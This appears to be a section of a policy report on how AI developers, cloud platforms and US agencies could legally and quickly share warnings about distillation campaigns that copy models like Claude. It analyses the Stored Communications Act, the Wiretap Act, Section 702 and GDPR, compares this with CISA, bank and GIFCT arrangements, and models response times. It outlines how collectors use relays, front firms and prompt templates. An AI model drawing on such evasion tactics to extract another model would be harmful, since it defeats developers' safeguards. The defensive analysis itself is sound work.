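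## Communications privacy and surveillance law

A favorable antitrust letter would settle only what competitors may tell each other. The customers they discuss also have rights under communications privacy law, and that law applies when a company warns the FBI too.

In a hypothetical case, a small software firm in Singapore has an account with Anthropic, connects through a relay in Virginia, and sends Claude 26 requests a day, about the average in Alibaba's campaign. Anthropic suspects that the firm is a front for a collector. Anthropic holds the firm's prompts and Claude's answers, along with records such as the firm's name, payment card, internet addresses and times of use. How quickly Anthropic can warn anyone depends on which of these it wants to send, and to whom.

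### Contents and records

The main American law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) explains that one part, the Wiretap Act, governs the interception of messages in real time, and another, the Stored Communications Act (SCA), governs stored data.

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) restricts two kinds of company that serve the public. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email provider does. A remote computing service stores or processes customers' data, as a cloud platform does. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* bars both from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. They may share account records more freely, except with the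 government.

| Data | To another company | To a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden without an exception |
| Account records | Allowed | Forbidden without an exception |
| Totals that reveal nothing about any one customer | Allowed | Allowed, in the Justice Department's view |

The "contents" of a communication include information about its substance or meaning as well as its exact words, so an analyst's note that the firm keeps asking for step-by-step tax calculations might count.

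The exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The most useful exception in distillation cases lets a provider make disclosures "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights or property. The 1986 law protects the Singapore firm too, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the law covers foreigners' messages on American servers.

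A company that breaks the SCA's disclosure rules can be sued but not prosecuted, according to the Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014). A successful plaintiff can receive at least $1,000, although some courts first require proof of actual harm. If a company unlawfully shared a thousand honest users' prompts with a rival and each user won damages, it would owe at least $1 million.

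### Whether the SCA covers AI chat services

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act (SCA) decades before chatbots existed, and courts haven't settled whether it covers them. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. She writes that for more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that a browser and a website exchange as electronic communications, even though no human reads them at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications, and a prompt is much like a search query.

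She finds some support in a warrant that Homeland Security Investigations obtained for a ChatGPT user's data, because the agent's affidavit cited the SCA. But she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of covered service.

One argument against applying the Stored Communications Act to chatbot conversations is that the user writes to the chatbot, not through it to someone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the law doesn't apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. If OpenAI is a party to its users' chats, the law may not apply to records sought from OpenAI. In response, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026)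 argues that a prompt can be an electronic communication even if no second person takes part. It also proposes a modern definition of "processing services", which suggests that the present wording leaves room for doubt.

A 2024 ruling by a California appeals court makes it less clear whether the SCA covers some AI developers. The court held that Meta and Snap fell outside the SCA because they could use customers' data for their own business purposes. By that reasoning, a developer that trains on its users' chats might also be exempt, while one that promises business customers never to use their data would remain covered. EFF, a digital-rights group, has asked the California Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind federal courts, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the SCA applies.

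### From one developer to another

Anthropic wants to know whether the Singapore firm also queries GPT. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) lets Anthropic send OpenAI the firm's name, payment card, relay address and times of use immediately, because it allows disclosure of records to "any person other than a governmental entity" (text from FindLaw). Anthropic's contract with the firm or a state privacy law could still forbid some of this, and it is still unclear whether antitrust law allows sharing customers' names.

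The prompts are legally harder to share. Anthropic may disclose them to protect its own property, but the exception that allows this doesn't mention a competitor's property. The disclosure arguably protects Anthropic if it needs OpenAI's help to identify who is copying Claude, but the argument is much weaker if Anthropic only wants to help OpenAI defend GPT. The exception's phrase "necessarily incident" also suggests that Anthropic should send no more than it needs, perhaps forty prompts that show a common template instead of the suspected firm's entire history.

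If the SCA applies, Anthropic could also argue that it is the recipient of every prompt sent to Claude, and that a recipient can consent to a communication's disclosure. In 2001, a federal court in New York accepted a similar argument from an advertising company whose client websites had consented to it accessing what visitors sent them. But a court might hesitate to extend that reasoning to chatbots, since it would let developers disclose nearly everything their users write.

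Anthropic could sue the firm and demand the firm's own copies of its chats, but it probably couldn't make OpenAI hand over their contents. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that the SCA limits what litigants can subpoena from an AI company that isn't a party to the case.

The law needn't delay an exchange of payment card details and relay addresses. Legal review of prompts is likely to take longer, and may be worthwhile only when those records produce no match.

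### From a cloud platform to the developer

The same firm could also use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic might then not know that the firm existed. The SCA covers a cloud platform more clearly than a chatbot, because the act defines a remote computing service as one that stores or processes customers' data.

Amazon could give Anthropic billing records without violating the Stored Communications Act (SCA). But sharing prompts or answers could break Amazon's promise to keep them from Anthropic, even if an SCA exception allowed it. The SCA's exception for protecting property is hard to apply because Anthropic, not Amazon, owns Claude. Amazon would have to show that the fraud also harmed its own service.

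Such promises make commercial sense. A hospital may want Claude to summarize patients' files without giving another company access to them, and a bank negotiating a merger with one of Anthropic's investors may not want that investor to see its prompts. A platform that routinely shared prompts could lose these customers to one that didn't.

Promises to delete data create a different problem, because a company can't search data it no longer has. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms let it keep API prompts for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. With a 30-day limit, a 21-day legal review uses up more than two thirds of the time a recipient has to look for matching prompts. Under the same limit, if a warning arrives 60 days after a campaign begins, the prompts from the first 30 days have already been deleted.

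Zero retention hampers investigations more, because software can check each prompt as it arrives but analysts can't go back later and compare thousands of them. They have to rely on account records, which companies normally keep much longer for billing.

The developer can avoid much of the legal difficulty by sending its information to the platform instead. Anthropic gives Amazon the relay's address and a description of the collector's methods. Amazon searches its own systems, finds the Singapore firm and suspends it, without showing Anthropic any prompts. But Amazon has to do the work and give up a paying customer based on outside evidence. Anthropic could write the platform's duties and a response deadline into their distribution contract.

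Platforms could also change their customer terms to allow the disclosure of prompts they flag as probable distillation. That would satisfy the Stored Communications Act's consent exception if the customer genuinely agreed. A hospital that fears being flagged by mistake would still object, so the platform might have to offer different terms to customers whose identity it has verified.

### Watching an account live

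The Wiretap Act, which generally prohibits intercepting the contents of communications, covers reading the firm's messages as they arrive. The Act lets a party to a communication record it, so Anthropic can read prompts sent to its own service, although some states also require the other party's consent.

An intermediary, such as a network operator or cloud platform, needs a different justification for intercepting messages. The Wiretap Act lets a provider's employees intercept and disclose messages in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. An operator can therefore investigate attacks on its own network, but it can't use this exception to read customers' traffic just because Anthropic has asked for help.

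In 2001, Congress added an exception to wiretap law that lets investigators intercept a computer trespasser's messages without a wiretap order if the computer's owner agrees. The messages must be relevant to a lawful investigation, and the investigators may not collect anyone else's. An intruder who breaks into Anthropic's servers to copy model weights is clearly a trespasser, so the FBI could start intercepting his messages the same day with Anthropic's permission.

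The Singapore firm is a less obvious trespasser because it has an account. The definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the owner knows has an existing contract for access to the computer. Anthropic could argue that the firm signed up under a false identity, so Anthropic doesn't know who is behind the contract. The firm could answer that Anthropic knew the account, took its money and answered its questions. The case for the trespasser exception would be much stronger if someone had used a stolen login, since the thief never had a contract.

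### From a company to the FBI or NSA

To warn the FBI about the firm, Anthropic needs an exception even for the account records that it could freely give OpenAI. The Department of Justice told companies in a 2014 paper that they may share totals and technical characteristics that don't reveal anything about a particular customer. Anthropic could therefore report that traffic from relays had tripled in a week, but it would need an exception to report that a particular account sends 26 requests a day. By the department's reasoning, even the total traffic to one customer's permanent internet address is protected. The paper doesn't bind courts, but it shows how little detail the government thinks companies may volunteer.

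The exception for protecting rights or property also applies to disclosures to the government, and a company that reports fraud against itself can reasonably invoke it. A company may also give police the contents of communications that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but an analyst who searches for distillation prompts doesn't find them inadvertently. The exception for life-threatening emergencies doesn't cover copying a model. If distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat, the 2015 Act overrides these limits for the indicators it covers.

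Agents can also compel disclosure, usually with a subpoena for a customer's name and payment details, while contents generally require a warrant from a judge. Brookings points out that the SCA still lets the government demand some contents with less than a warrant. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI insists on a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". A warrant requires probable cause that someone committed a crime. A breach of contract isn't enough, but using false identities and stolen payment cards might be.

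The FBI might prefer to ask for every account that has used a certain prompt template. Such a reverse search starts with behavior and looks for the people behind it. Pfefferkorn thinks OpenAI may be able to carry one out, though the demand would conflict with OpenAI's rule that the government must identify the accounts it wants. She warns against overbroad searches of this kind, and Google's experience shows why. After Google began complying with warrants for every phone in a given area, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

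The Supreme Court considered such location searches in *Chatrie*, decided in 2026. According to commentary from Best Lawyers, the Court's reasoning also supports privacy for chatbot prompts, but the ruling alone doesn't protect chat logs. Anthropic can search its own logs for its own reasons without a warrant. If it searched whenever the FBI asked, a court might treat it as the government's agent and apply constitutional limits to its searches.

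### Section 702 and relays on American soil

The NSA can also learn about the Singapore firm through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without an individual warrant. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year. A court approves the program's general rules annually, and the agencies can then require American communications companies to hand over what specific targets send and receive.

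If the NSA already knows the engineer who runs the campaign, it can ask for messages from his American email account and may also be able to demand his Claude prompts. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) points out that the SCA's definitions of a provider also shape Section 702. In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must comply with Section 702, so it probably covers AI developers even if their status under the SCA is uncertain.

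Agencies may not use Section 702 to target anyone inside the United States, or an American anywhere. An investigator who starts with the traffic sees a machine in Virginia sending data to a server in Oregon. That machine could belong to an American reseller or be a hijacked home router. The NSA can't select its traffic for collection under Section 702 until an analyst has good reason to believe that a foreigner abroad is using it. Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, told senators in 2021 that foreign hackers took advantage of this blind spot by working through American infrastructure.

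The FBI can investigate inside the country, but it needs legal process to obtain data from the relay's operator. By the time it learns who rented the relay, the collector may have moved to another. The developer is often in the best position to connect the domestic and foreign investigations. If the SCA permits, it can give the FBI a suspect's payment details, and the NSA can then look for the same person abroad. The company and at least one agency must therefore exchange information before the foreign collection can begin.

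The target must also be a likely source of foreign intelligence in one of the court-approved categories, which are partly secret. LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, an Associated Press report, mentions the program's valuable insight into ransomware attacks, so private criminals aren't necessarily beyond its reach. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a commercial AI company qualifies.

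### What the June 2026 lapse changed

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed a deadline to renew it, according to Shutt in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's latest approval runs out, and the court had approved the program in March for a year.

The law had still not been renewed in November. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Intercept, says the court's approval runs through March 17, 2027. It also reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a hearing that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. Clayton was asking Congress to renew the law and had every reason to stress any damage, so his answer is fairly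 good evidence that the lapse hasn't slowed the tracking of collectors much.

The greater risk is that companies stop cooperating. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that in April some telecom carriers indicated they might leave the program if the law expired, because they feared lawsuits. Companies are still legally required to comply, and McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected court challenges to fail, but a challenge could interrupt collection while judges considered it. The government also probably can't add a category for AI theft, if it needs one, until Congress renews the law.

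After March 17, the agencies would have to rely more on other powers. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes that they can still seek individual court orders and use emergency provisions, because neither expired. An individual order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This could be difficult to show for an engineer at a private company, because the September advisory said only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns.

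Congress is divided over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. In April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029 that included criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no general warrant requirement. The Senate refused to take it up. Another bill, H.R. 7816, has an exception for searches that use a known cybersecurity threat signature. The text on BillSponsor limits this exception to finding and protecting the targets of malicious software, and a distillation campaign doesn't need malicious software.

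### European data protection law

A freelance programmer in Germany would have stronger rights than the Singapore firm, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's data, not companies'. The GDPR applies to American developers that offer their services in Europe, and it requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including names, payment details and usually internet addresses. By contrast, America's SCA lets a company give its account records to another company without needing a particular reason.

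Under the GDPR, a developer's most likely legal basis for using customer data against a distillation campaign is a "legitimate interest". The developer must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the customer's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's introductory text lists network security as such an interest, including preventing unauthorized access and stopping malicious code, when the use of data is strictly necessary and proportionate. It also lists fraud prevention, which may be a better fit for a campaign that uses false identities because no one has to call the campaign a cyberattack.

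This test is more flexible than the SCA's rule on contents. A developer could share a few of the programmer's prompts if they were essential to identifying a collector and the developer removed irrelevant personal details. The developer can also prepare the assessment before a campaign begins, then check only that the new case fits it once the campaign is under way.

The GDPR adds other duties, however. The company that receives his data normally has to inform him within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose for which it uses the data. He can ask for a copy and object to its use. If a developer bans him through an automated decision that seriously affects him, it may have to let a person review the decision. Sending his data to the United States requires a recognized transfer arrangement. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or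 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### Wrong flags and the case for limits

Some suspects on a shared list will be innocent. If a developer shares a list of 25,000 suspect accounts and one in twenty belongs to an honest customer, 1,250 honest customers come under suspicion. If six companies act on the same list, those customers may lose access to all the leading models at once, along with work that depends on them. Each company could assume that another had checked the evidence.

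Many people use chatbots to discuss illness, debts or legal trouble, so a disclosure can hurt them even if they keep their accounts. The risk is greater for people in China. A professor there who buys cheap access through a relay may use it to read about censored subjects, and could be in danger if records of his questions leaked. An American researcher with colleagues in China might face an investigation that she couldn't see or challenge because of an entry in an intelligence database.

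Past surveillance gives civil-liberties groups reason to distrust assurances that agencies will use the data carefully. More than two dozen organizations, including the ACLU and EFF, wrote to congressional leaders in November to oppose a quick renewal of Section 702. In the letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they said officials had abused the program to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups also want to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Agencies could similarly get account records without a warrant if developers gave them to a private sharing center that then passed them to the government.

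US officials argue that requiring a warrant to search messages already collected is legally unnecessary and too cumbersome, and that they have reduced improper searches, according to LEX 18. Developers could add that most warnings need only a payment card or relay address, not a user's conversations. Unchecked AI theft also hurts honest customers, because a developer may respond by demanding identity documents from everyone or hiding the model's reasoning.

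These replies are fairly persuasive for small exchanges of records between developers, which the SCA already permits. They are weaker for bulk transfers of prompts to agencies, because an agency may keep the data after the campaign ends and use it for other purposes. Getting a warrant takes time, but a developer can close an account on its own service without waiting for one.

Companies could also reduce the harm from wrong flags without slowing their response. They could attach an expiry date to each warning, require every recipient to check its own evidence, and tell banned customers how to appeal. If an appeal succeeds, the company that sent the warning could notify every recipient. Only the recipient's own check has to happen before the account is closed, and a careful company would make that check anyway.

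## Faster arrangements in other fields and what they offer AI companies

Organizations in other fields also have to pass on urgent warnings about customers, rivals and other people's computers. CISA can warn a hospital about an intruder in under an hour, American banks can discuss a suspicious customer with a competitor, and social media companies have a joint procedure for handling videos that attackers make of their killings. Where these arrangements are fast, the main reason is that participants settled the difficult questions before the emergency.

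### CISA's ransomware warnings

Ransomware gangs encrypt an organization's files and demand payment to unlock them. After breaking in, they often wait "hours to days" before encrypting files, according to CISA's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*. Since late 2022, CISA has used that time to warn victims.

CISA relies on tips from researchers, security companies and internet infrastructure operators, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that intelligence agencies contribute too. For example, a researcher watching a gang's control server might see a school district's network connect to it. CISA then contacts the network's owner with advice on removing the intruder.

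CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, and the total reached 4,300 by August 2025. That leaves about 1,000 for the first seven months of 2025, or roughly 140 a month, down from at least 175 a month in 2024. The figures are rounded, and the drop could come from fewer attacks, fewer tips or fewer staff.

CISA can send a warning within an hour of a tip, and most warnings go out the same day, according to DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, which draws on an interview with Dave Stern, the program's leader. How much time this gives the victim depends on how long the ransomware gang waits before encrypting. Suppose a gang waits 24 hours, a researcher notices the intrusion after six, and CISA calls an hour later. The victim has 17 hours left. If the gang waits only five hours, the same warning comes two hours too late. DeGrazia also notes that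 intruders can take control of a whole network within eight or nine minutes, so a warning may prevent the encryption but seldom the break-in.

CISA says early warnings prevented encryption at 154 or more healthcare organizations in 2023. It estimates that all its warnings saved more than $9 billion, or about $2 million per warning. That estimate is hard to check because nobody can observe what the ransomware gangs would have done without the warnings.

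Legal clearance takes little time, mainly because CISA tells a victim about the victim's own network. CISA reveals nothing to competitors and doesn't need access to anyone's systems. The program runs through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which uses powers Congress granted in the 2021 defense act. The closest equivalent in AI would be a researcher or network operator telling Anthropic that a known relay is sending requests to Claude. That is legally much simpler than Anthropic telling OpenAI about a customer.

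The program's weaknesses are mostly practical. Some organizations suspect the call is a scam, and CISA can lose time looking for someone to call, so Stern advised organizations to publish a security contact on their websites. The program also depended heavily on Stern. Cybersecurity Dive's sources describe him as the only CISA employee sending the warnings, which averaged almost six a day in 2024, including weekends. CISA said in 2023 that field staff around the country contacted the victims, so he may have had help with the calls.

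Stern resigned on December 19, 2025, after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job in Boston at its disaster agency or leave. CISA said the program continued, and one source said the agency was preparing several employees to take over. Others said that researchers had trusted Stern personally and that private groups supplying tips were reconsidering how they worked with CISA.

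Only about 40 percent of CISA's staff were working during a shutdown of its parent department in early 2026. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress that intelligence sharing continued but that the agency's capacity for it was becoming "exceedingly strained" (MeriTalk, *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*). By September, CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In October it announced a yearlong review of its services but did not name those that would get fewer resources (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*). It is unclear how many ransomware warnings the agency now sends.

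### Banks and section 314

Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, gives banks a compulsory and a voluntary way to share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing.

Under section 314(a), investigators who certify that they have credible evidence can ask thousands of banks at once whether a suspect has an account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) reviews the requests and posts them on a secure site every two weeks. Banks generally search their accounts from the past 12 months and certain transactions from the past six, and have two weeks to reply. They report only matches, so investigators still need a subpoena or similar order to get the records.

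A request that just misses one batch can therefore take four weeks to answer, which is far too slow to stop a distillation campaign. That pace suits banks better, because they keep account records for years and investigators are often tracing money that has already moved. The regulation lets FinCEN set a shorter deadline, so a similar system for AI companies could require an answer within a day.

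Banks complained that the early requests were burdensome, and FinCEN suspended them in late 2002. FinCEN resumed them in early 2003 in regular batches, which made the work predictable but meant that each request had to wait for the next batch.

Section 314(b) lets banks share information with each other voluntarily. A bank registers with FinCEN every year, checks that the other bank has also registered, and agrees to protect the information and use it only for permitted purposes. In return, it gets a safe harbor against lawsuits under federal law, state law and contracts, including lawsuits for not telling the customer about the sharing. Banks still may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

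This safe harbor would solve two problems that AI companies face. Cloud platforms promise customers not to share their prompts with a model's developer, but Congress can protect a company that breaks such a promise for a specific purpose, as it did in the bank law. Banks also don't have to prove money laundering before they share information. FinCEN confirmed in December 2020 that they need only a reasonable basis to believe the information relates to possible money laundering or terrorist activity. AI developers have no such assurance about distillation under the 2015 Act.

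AI developers can't use section 314(b) themselves, because they aren't financial institutions. The section permits banks to share information but sets no deadline for a reply, and the other bank can refuse to answer. An innocent customer may also lose accounts at several banks without learning that they discussed her. A shared list of suspected collectors creates the same danger.

### The protocol for attackers' videos

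Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. In March 2019, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and found more than 800 visually distinct versions. GIFCT then created its Content Incident Protocol for such cases.

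GIFCT activates the protocol when an attacker or accomplice has filmed a killing or attempted killing and the footage is spreading online. GIFCT then alerts its members, who add hashes of the footage to a shared database. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and copies of the file produce the same or a similar code. Each company searches its own platform for matches and decides whether to remove them. The protocol is an agreement among the members, and no special law governs it. A hash doesn't reveal who uploaded the video, so the companies can share hashes without sharing customer data.

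GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a gunman in Halle, Germany, broadcast his attack on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. Twitch said about five people watched live and some 2,200 viewed the recording in the half hour before the company removed it. In May 2022, Twitch cut off another gunman's broadcast in Buffalo, New York, less than two minutes after the violence began. GIFCT activated the protocol the same day. The attack began at about 2:30 p.m., so activation took at most nine and a half hours.

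So the protocol was much slower than the platform on which the video first appeared. It is meant to help the other platforms, and it did so with mixed success. One copy of the Buffalo video drew more than three million views on Streamable, a smaller video site. A joint alert helps only if it reaches the sites where copies end up. People can also alter a video until its hash no longer matches.

| Arrangement | What starts it | Legal basis | Speed | Who acts on it |
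|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's warnings | A tip about an intruder | Agency powers, voluntary tips | Under an hour at best, mostly same day | The victim |
| Section 314(a) | A certified request from investigators | Law that requires banks to search | Two weeks to reply | Investigators |
| Section 314(b) | A bank's suspicion | Safe harbor for voluntary sharing | No deadline | Each bank |
| GIFCT protocol | Attacker's video spreading online | Agreement among members | Same day in Buffalo | Each platform |

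### Decisions that companies can make beforehand

An agreed trigger saves time otherwise spent debating whether a case is serious enough. GIFCT's staff only have to decide whether the video meets the criteria. AI companies could agree to send a warning whenever, say, 100 accounts share payment details and a prompt template. They would have to keep the threshold secret, or collectors would stay just below it. GIFCT has less need for secrecy, because an attacker who wants an audience won't hide his video.

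A legal deadline can also act as a trigger. A planned federal rule would generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. The White House was still reviewing the rule on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is unclear whether the rule would cover AI developers, which have no critical infrastructure sector of their own.

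Standard formats make it faster to link related reports, because a computer can compare two reports only if they describe the same thing in the same way. CISA's new reporting form, released on November 9, uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods. According to MeriTalk, this helps the agency connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated. GIFCT's hashes provide a standard way to match videos. Reports of distillation are harder to standardize because collectors can reword their prompts, so a shared format would have to cover payment details, sign-up patterns and timing as well as prompts.

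Legal clearance takes less time when permission is settled in advance, as it is for banks under section 314(b). But such permission can expire, and the 2015 Act's protections are due to do so on December 11. AI companies could write their own permissions into contracts, which don't depend on Congress, but a contract can't protect them from a customer's lawsuit.

Warnings move faster when a duty officer is always available to receive them and pass them on. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, allowing for leave. That is a small expense for companies that spend billions on data centers. Stern's departure shows the risk of relying on one person, although a rotating team may find it harder to win researchers' trust.

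The hub's powers affect how long the action stage takes. CISA can warn a victim but can't remove the intruder, and GIFCT can't delete a video from YouTube. The government's new ANCHOR-CI councils are also advisory, according to Edwards (2026), *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. A hub for AI companies could have more power if its members let it suspend matching accounts on all their services for 24 hours. This would save time but carry the antitrust risk of a group boycott, which an advisory hub largely avoids.

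### Researchers' proposals for AI

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a sharing center led by the Department of Homeland Security. They focus on tampering with models, such as planting harmful examples in training data, but the design could also work against distillation. Its members would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four cloud providers including Amazon and Oracle, and the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The center would bring in xAI and Oracle, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum, but still leave out resellers and telecom carriers.

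Companies would report incidents, new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns to agencies. Agencies would give companies profiles of attackers, evidence of who was behind an attack, and real-time alerts about current operations. The alerts could speed up detection, since an agency might know about a campaign before any company notices it.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing antitrust safe harbors don't necessarily protect companies that share information about attacks specific to machine learning. They want the department to create a new safe harbor and stop treating such information as competitively sensitive. The department probably can't do all of this alone, since an agency's guidance doesn't stop private antitrust suits. The federal center ordered in 2025 is still unfinished, so a design that depends on the same department may also take a long time.

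*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information sharing as the second most important of the areas they considered. Lisa Einstein, formerly CISA's chief AI officer, is a co-author. The paper recommends a dedicated coordination body, such as an ISAC, and lists smaller projects that could start without one. It names distillation as one of the threats that companies should face together.

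Several of these projects would save time during a campaign. Gekker and colleagues suggest extending MITRE ATT&CK and STIX/TAXII to cover attacks on AI. STIX is a common format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between computers. Extending these standards would probably be faster than inventing a new format, because many security teams already have software that uses them.

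They also propose ways to share incidents without exposing sensitive data, such as removing names, combining figures and limiting who has access. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would also fit. It lets two companies find out which entries appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could learn that they had 40 suspicious payment cards in common before their lawyers decided whether to discuss the customers. Replacing the entries with hashes is simpler but offers weaker protection. The older type of internet address, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fast computer can hash them all in seconds and see which ones match. Neither method can match cards if payment processors give the two companies different codes for the same card.

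Another option is a joint operations desk, where analysts from several companies work on the same incident. Gekker and colleagues call for such "fusion-style processes" within a coordination body, and for repeatable two-way exchanges with agencies. They also suggest helping AI companies obtain facility clearances, which let a company handle classified information. A cleared liaison at each developer could then receive a lead from the NSA the same day. The liaison would still need approved wording for colleagues without clearance, so the desk should include someone from the agency who can approve it quickly.

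Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit the firm. This matters more for its advice on audits than on sharing. A bigger weakness is that neither paper's sharing plan sets a deadline for passing on a warning. Gekker and colleagues say a sharing system should put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, but members would need a time limit, such as one hour, to tell whether it was working.

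### One campaign under three designs

Suppose a collector sends 300,000 requests a day through 3,000 accounts, divided equally among two developers and a cloud platform. After two days, one developer notices the campaign on its own service. It leaves the accounts open to avoid alerting the collector until the other two companies are ready, and then all three block the campaign together.

All the delays below are assumptions. With bilateral contact, the companies' lawyers take two weeks, finding the right people takes a day, and comparing records in pairs takes four days. The staffed hub has a duty officer, analysts and a list of information that members have already agreed to share. The automatic feed removes personal data using rules the lawyers approved once, then sends the indicators directly to the members' computers.

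| Stage | Bilateral contact | Staffed hub | Automatic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Legal clearance | 336 hours | 4 hours | None for each warning |
| Transmission | 24 hours | 1 hour | Seconds |
| Correlation | 96 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Action | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Total | 528 hours (22 days) | 89 hours (3.7 days) | 73 hours (3 days) |
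| Requests collected | 6.6 million | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |

The hub saves 439 hours compared with bilateral contact, and 332 of those hours come from legal clearance. The three companies could save those 332 hours without a hub by settling permission in advance. If they did that and kept calling each other, the response would take 196 hours, about eight days. With a hub that sent every warning through a five-day legal review, it would take 205 hours. On these assumptions, companies should agree on permission before they spend money on a building and staff.

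The hub also saves 107 hours in transmission and correlation, and would save more with more providers. The feed is 16 hours faster than the hub, which prevents the loss of 200,000 requests. None of the designs speeds up the first detection, though an early alert from an intelligence agency could.

### Where false alarms rise

The automatic feed could save another 24 hours if the members' software closed every matching account without human review, but false alarms would also do the most harm at this step. Suppose the warning contains 50 relay addresses, each used by 20 honest customers at each of the other two companies. The feed would flag 1,000 honest accounts at each company along with the 1,000 hostile ones. Closing all of them would cut off 2,000 honest customers across the two companies.

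Human review prevents most of those mistakes but needs enough people. If each check takes five minutes, reviewing 2,000 flagged accounts would take each company about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 reviewers. With seven reviewers, it would take three days, and the whole response would take about five.

The hub's analysts could reduce that work if they noticed that the relays also carry ordinary traffic and told members to check only accounts that match a second trace, such as the sign-up pattern. If this cut the honest accounts flagged at each company from 1,000 to 100, the same seven reviewers would finish in less than two days. The whole response would take a little over four days, so the hub would be faster than the feed.

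An automatic feed can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one developer reports an address, a second developer closes an account because of that report, and the second developer's software then reports the same address. The cloud platform receives two reports based on a single observation. An analyst can ask where the second report came from, but software can't detect the repetition without a record of each report's origin. A collector who gained access to the feed could also add a competitor's addresses to it.

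Bilateral contact probably produces the fewest false alarms, because the people involved can question each other about the evidence. It also misses the most, since a developer may not know that it should call the cloud platform. Companies could combine the designs by automatically sending strong indicators, such as a payment card linked to forty banned accounts, and leaving relay addresses for the hub's analysts to review.
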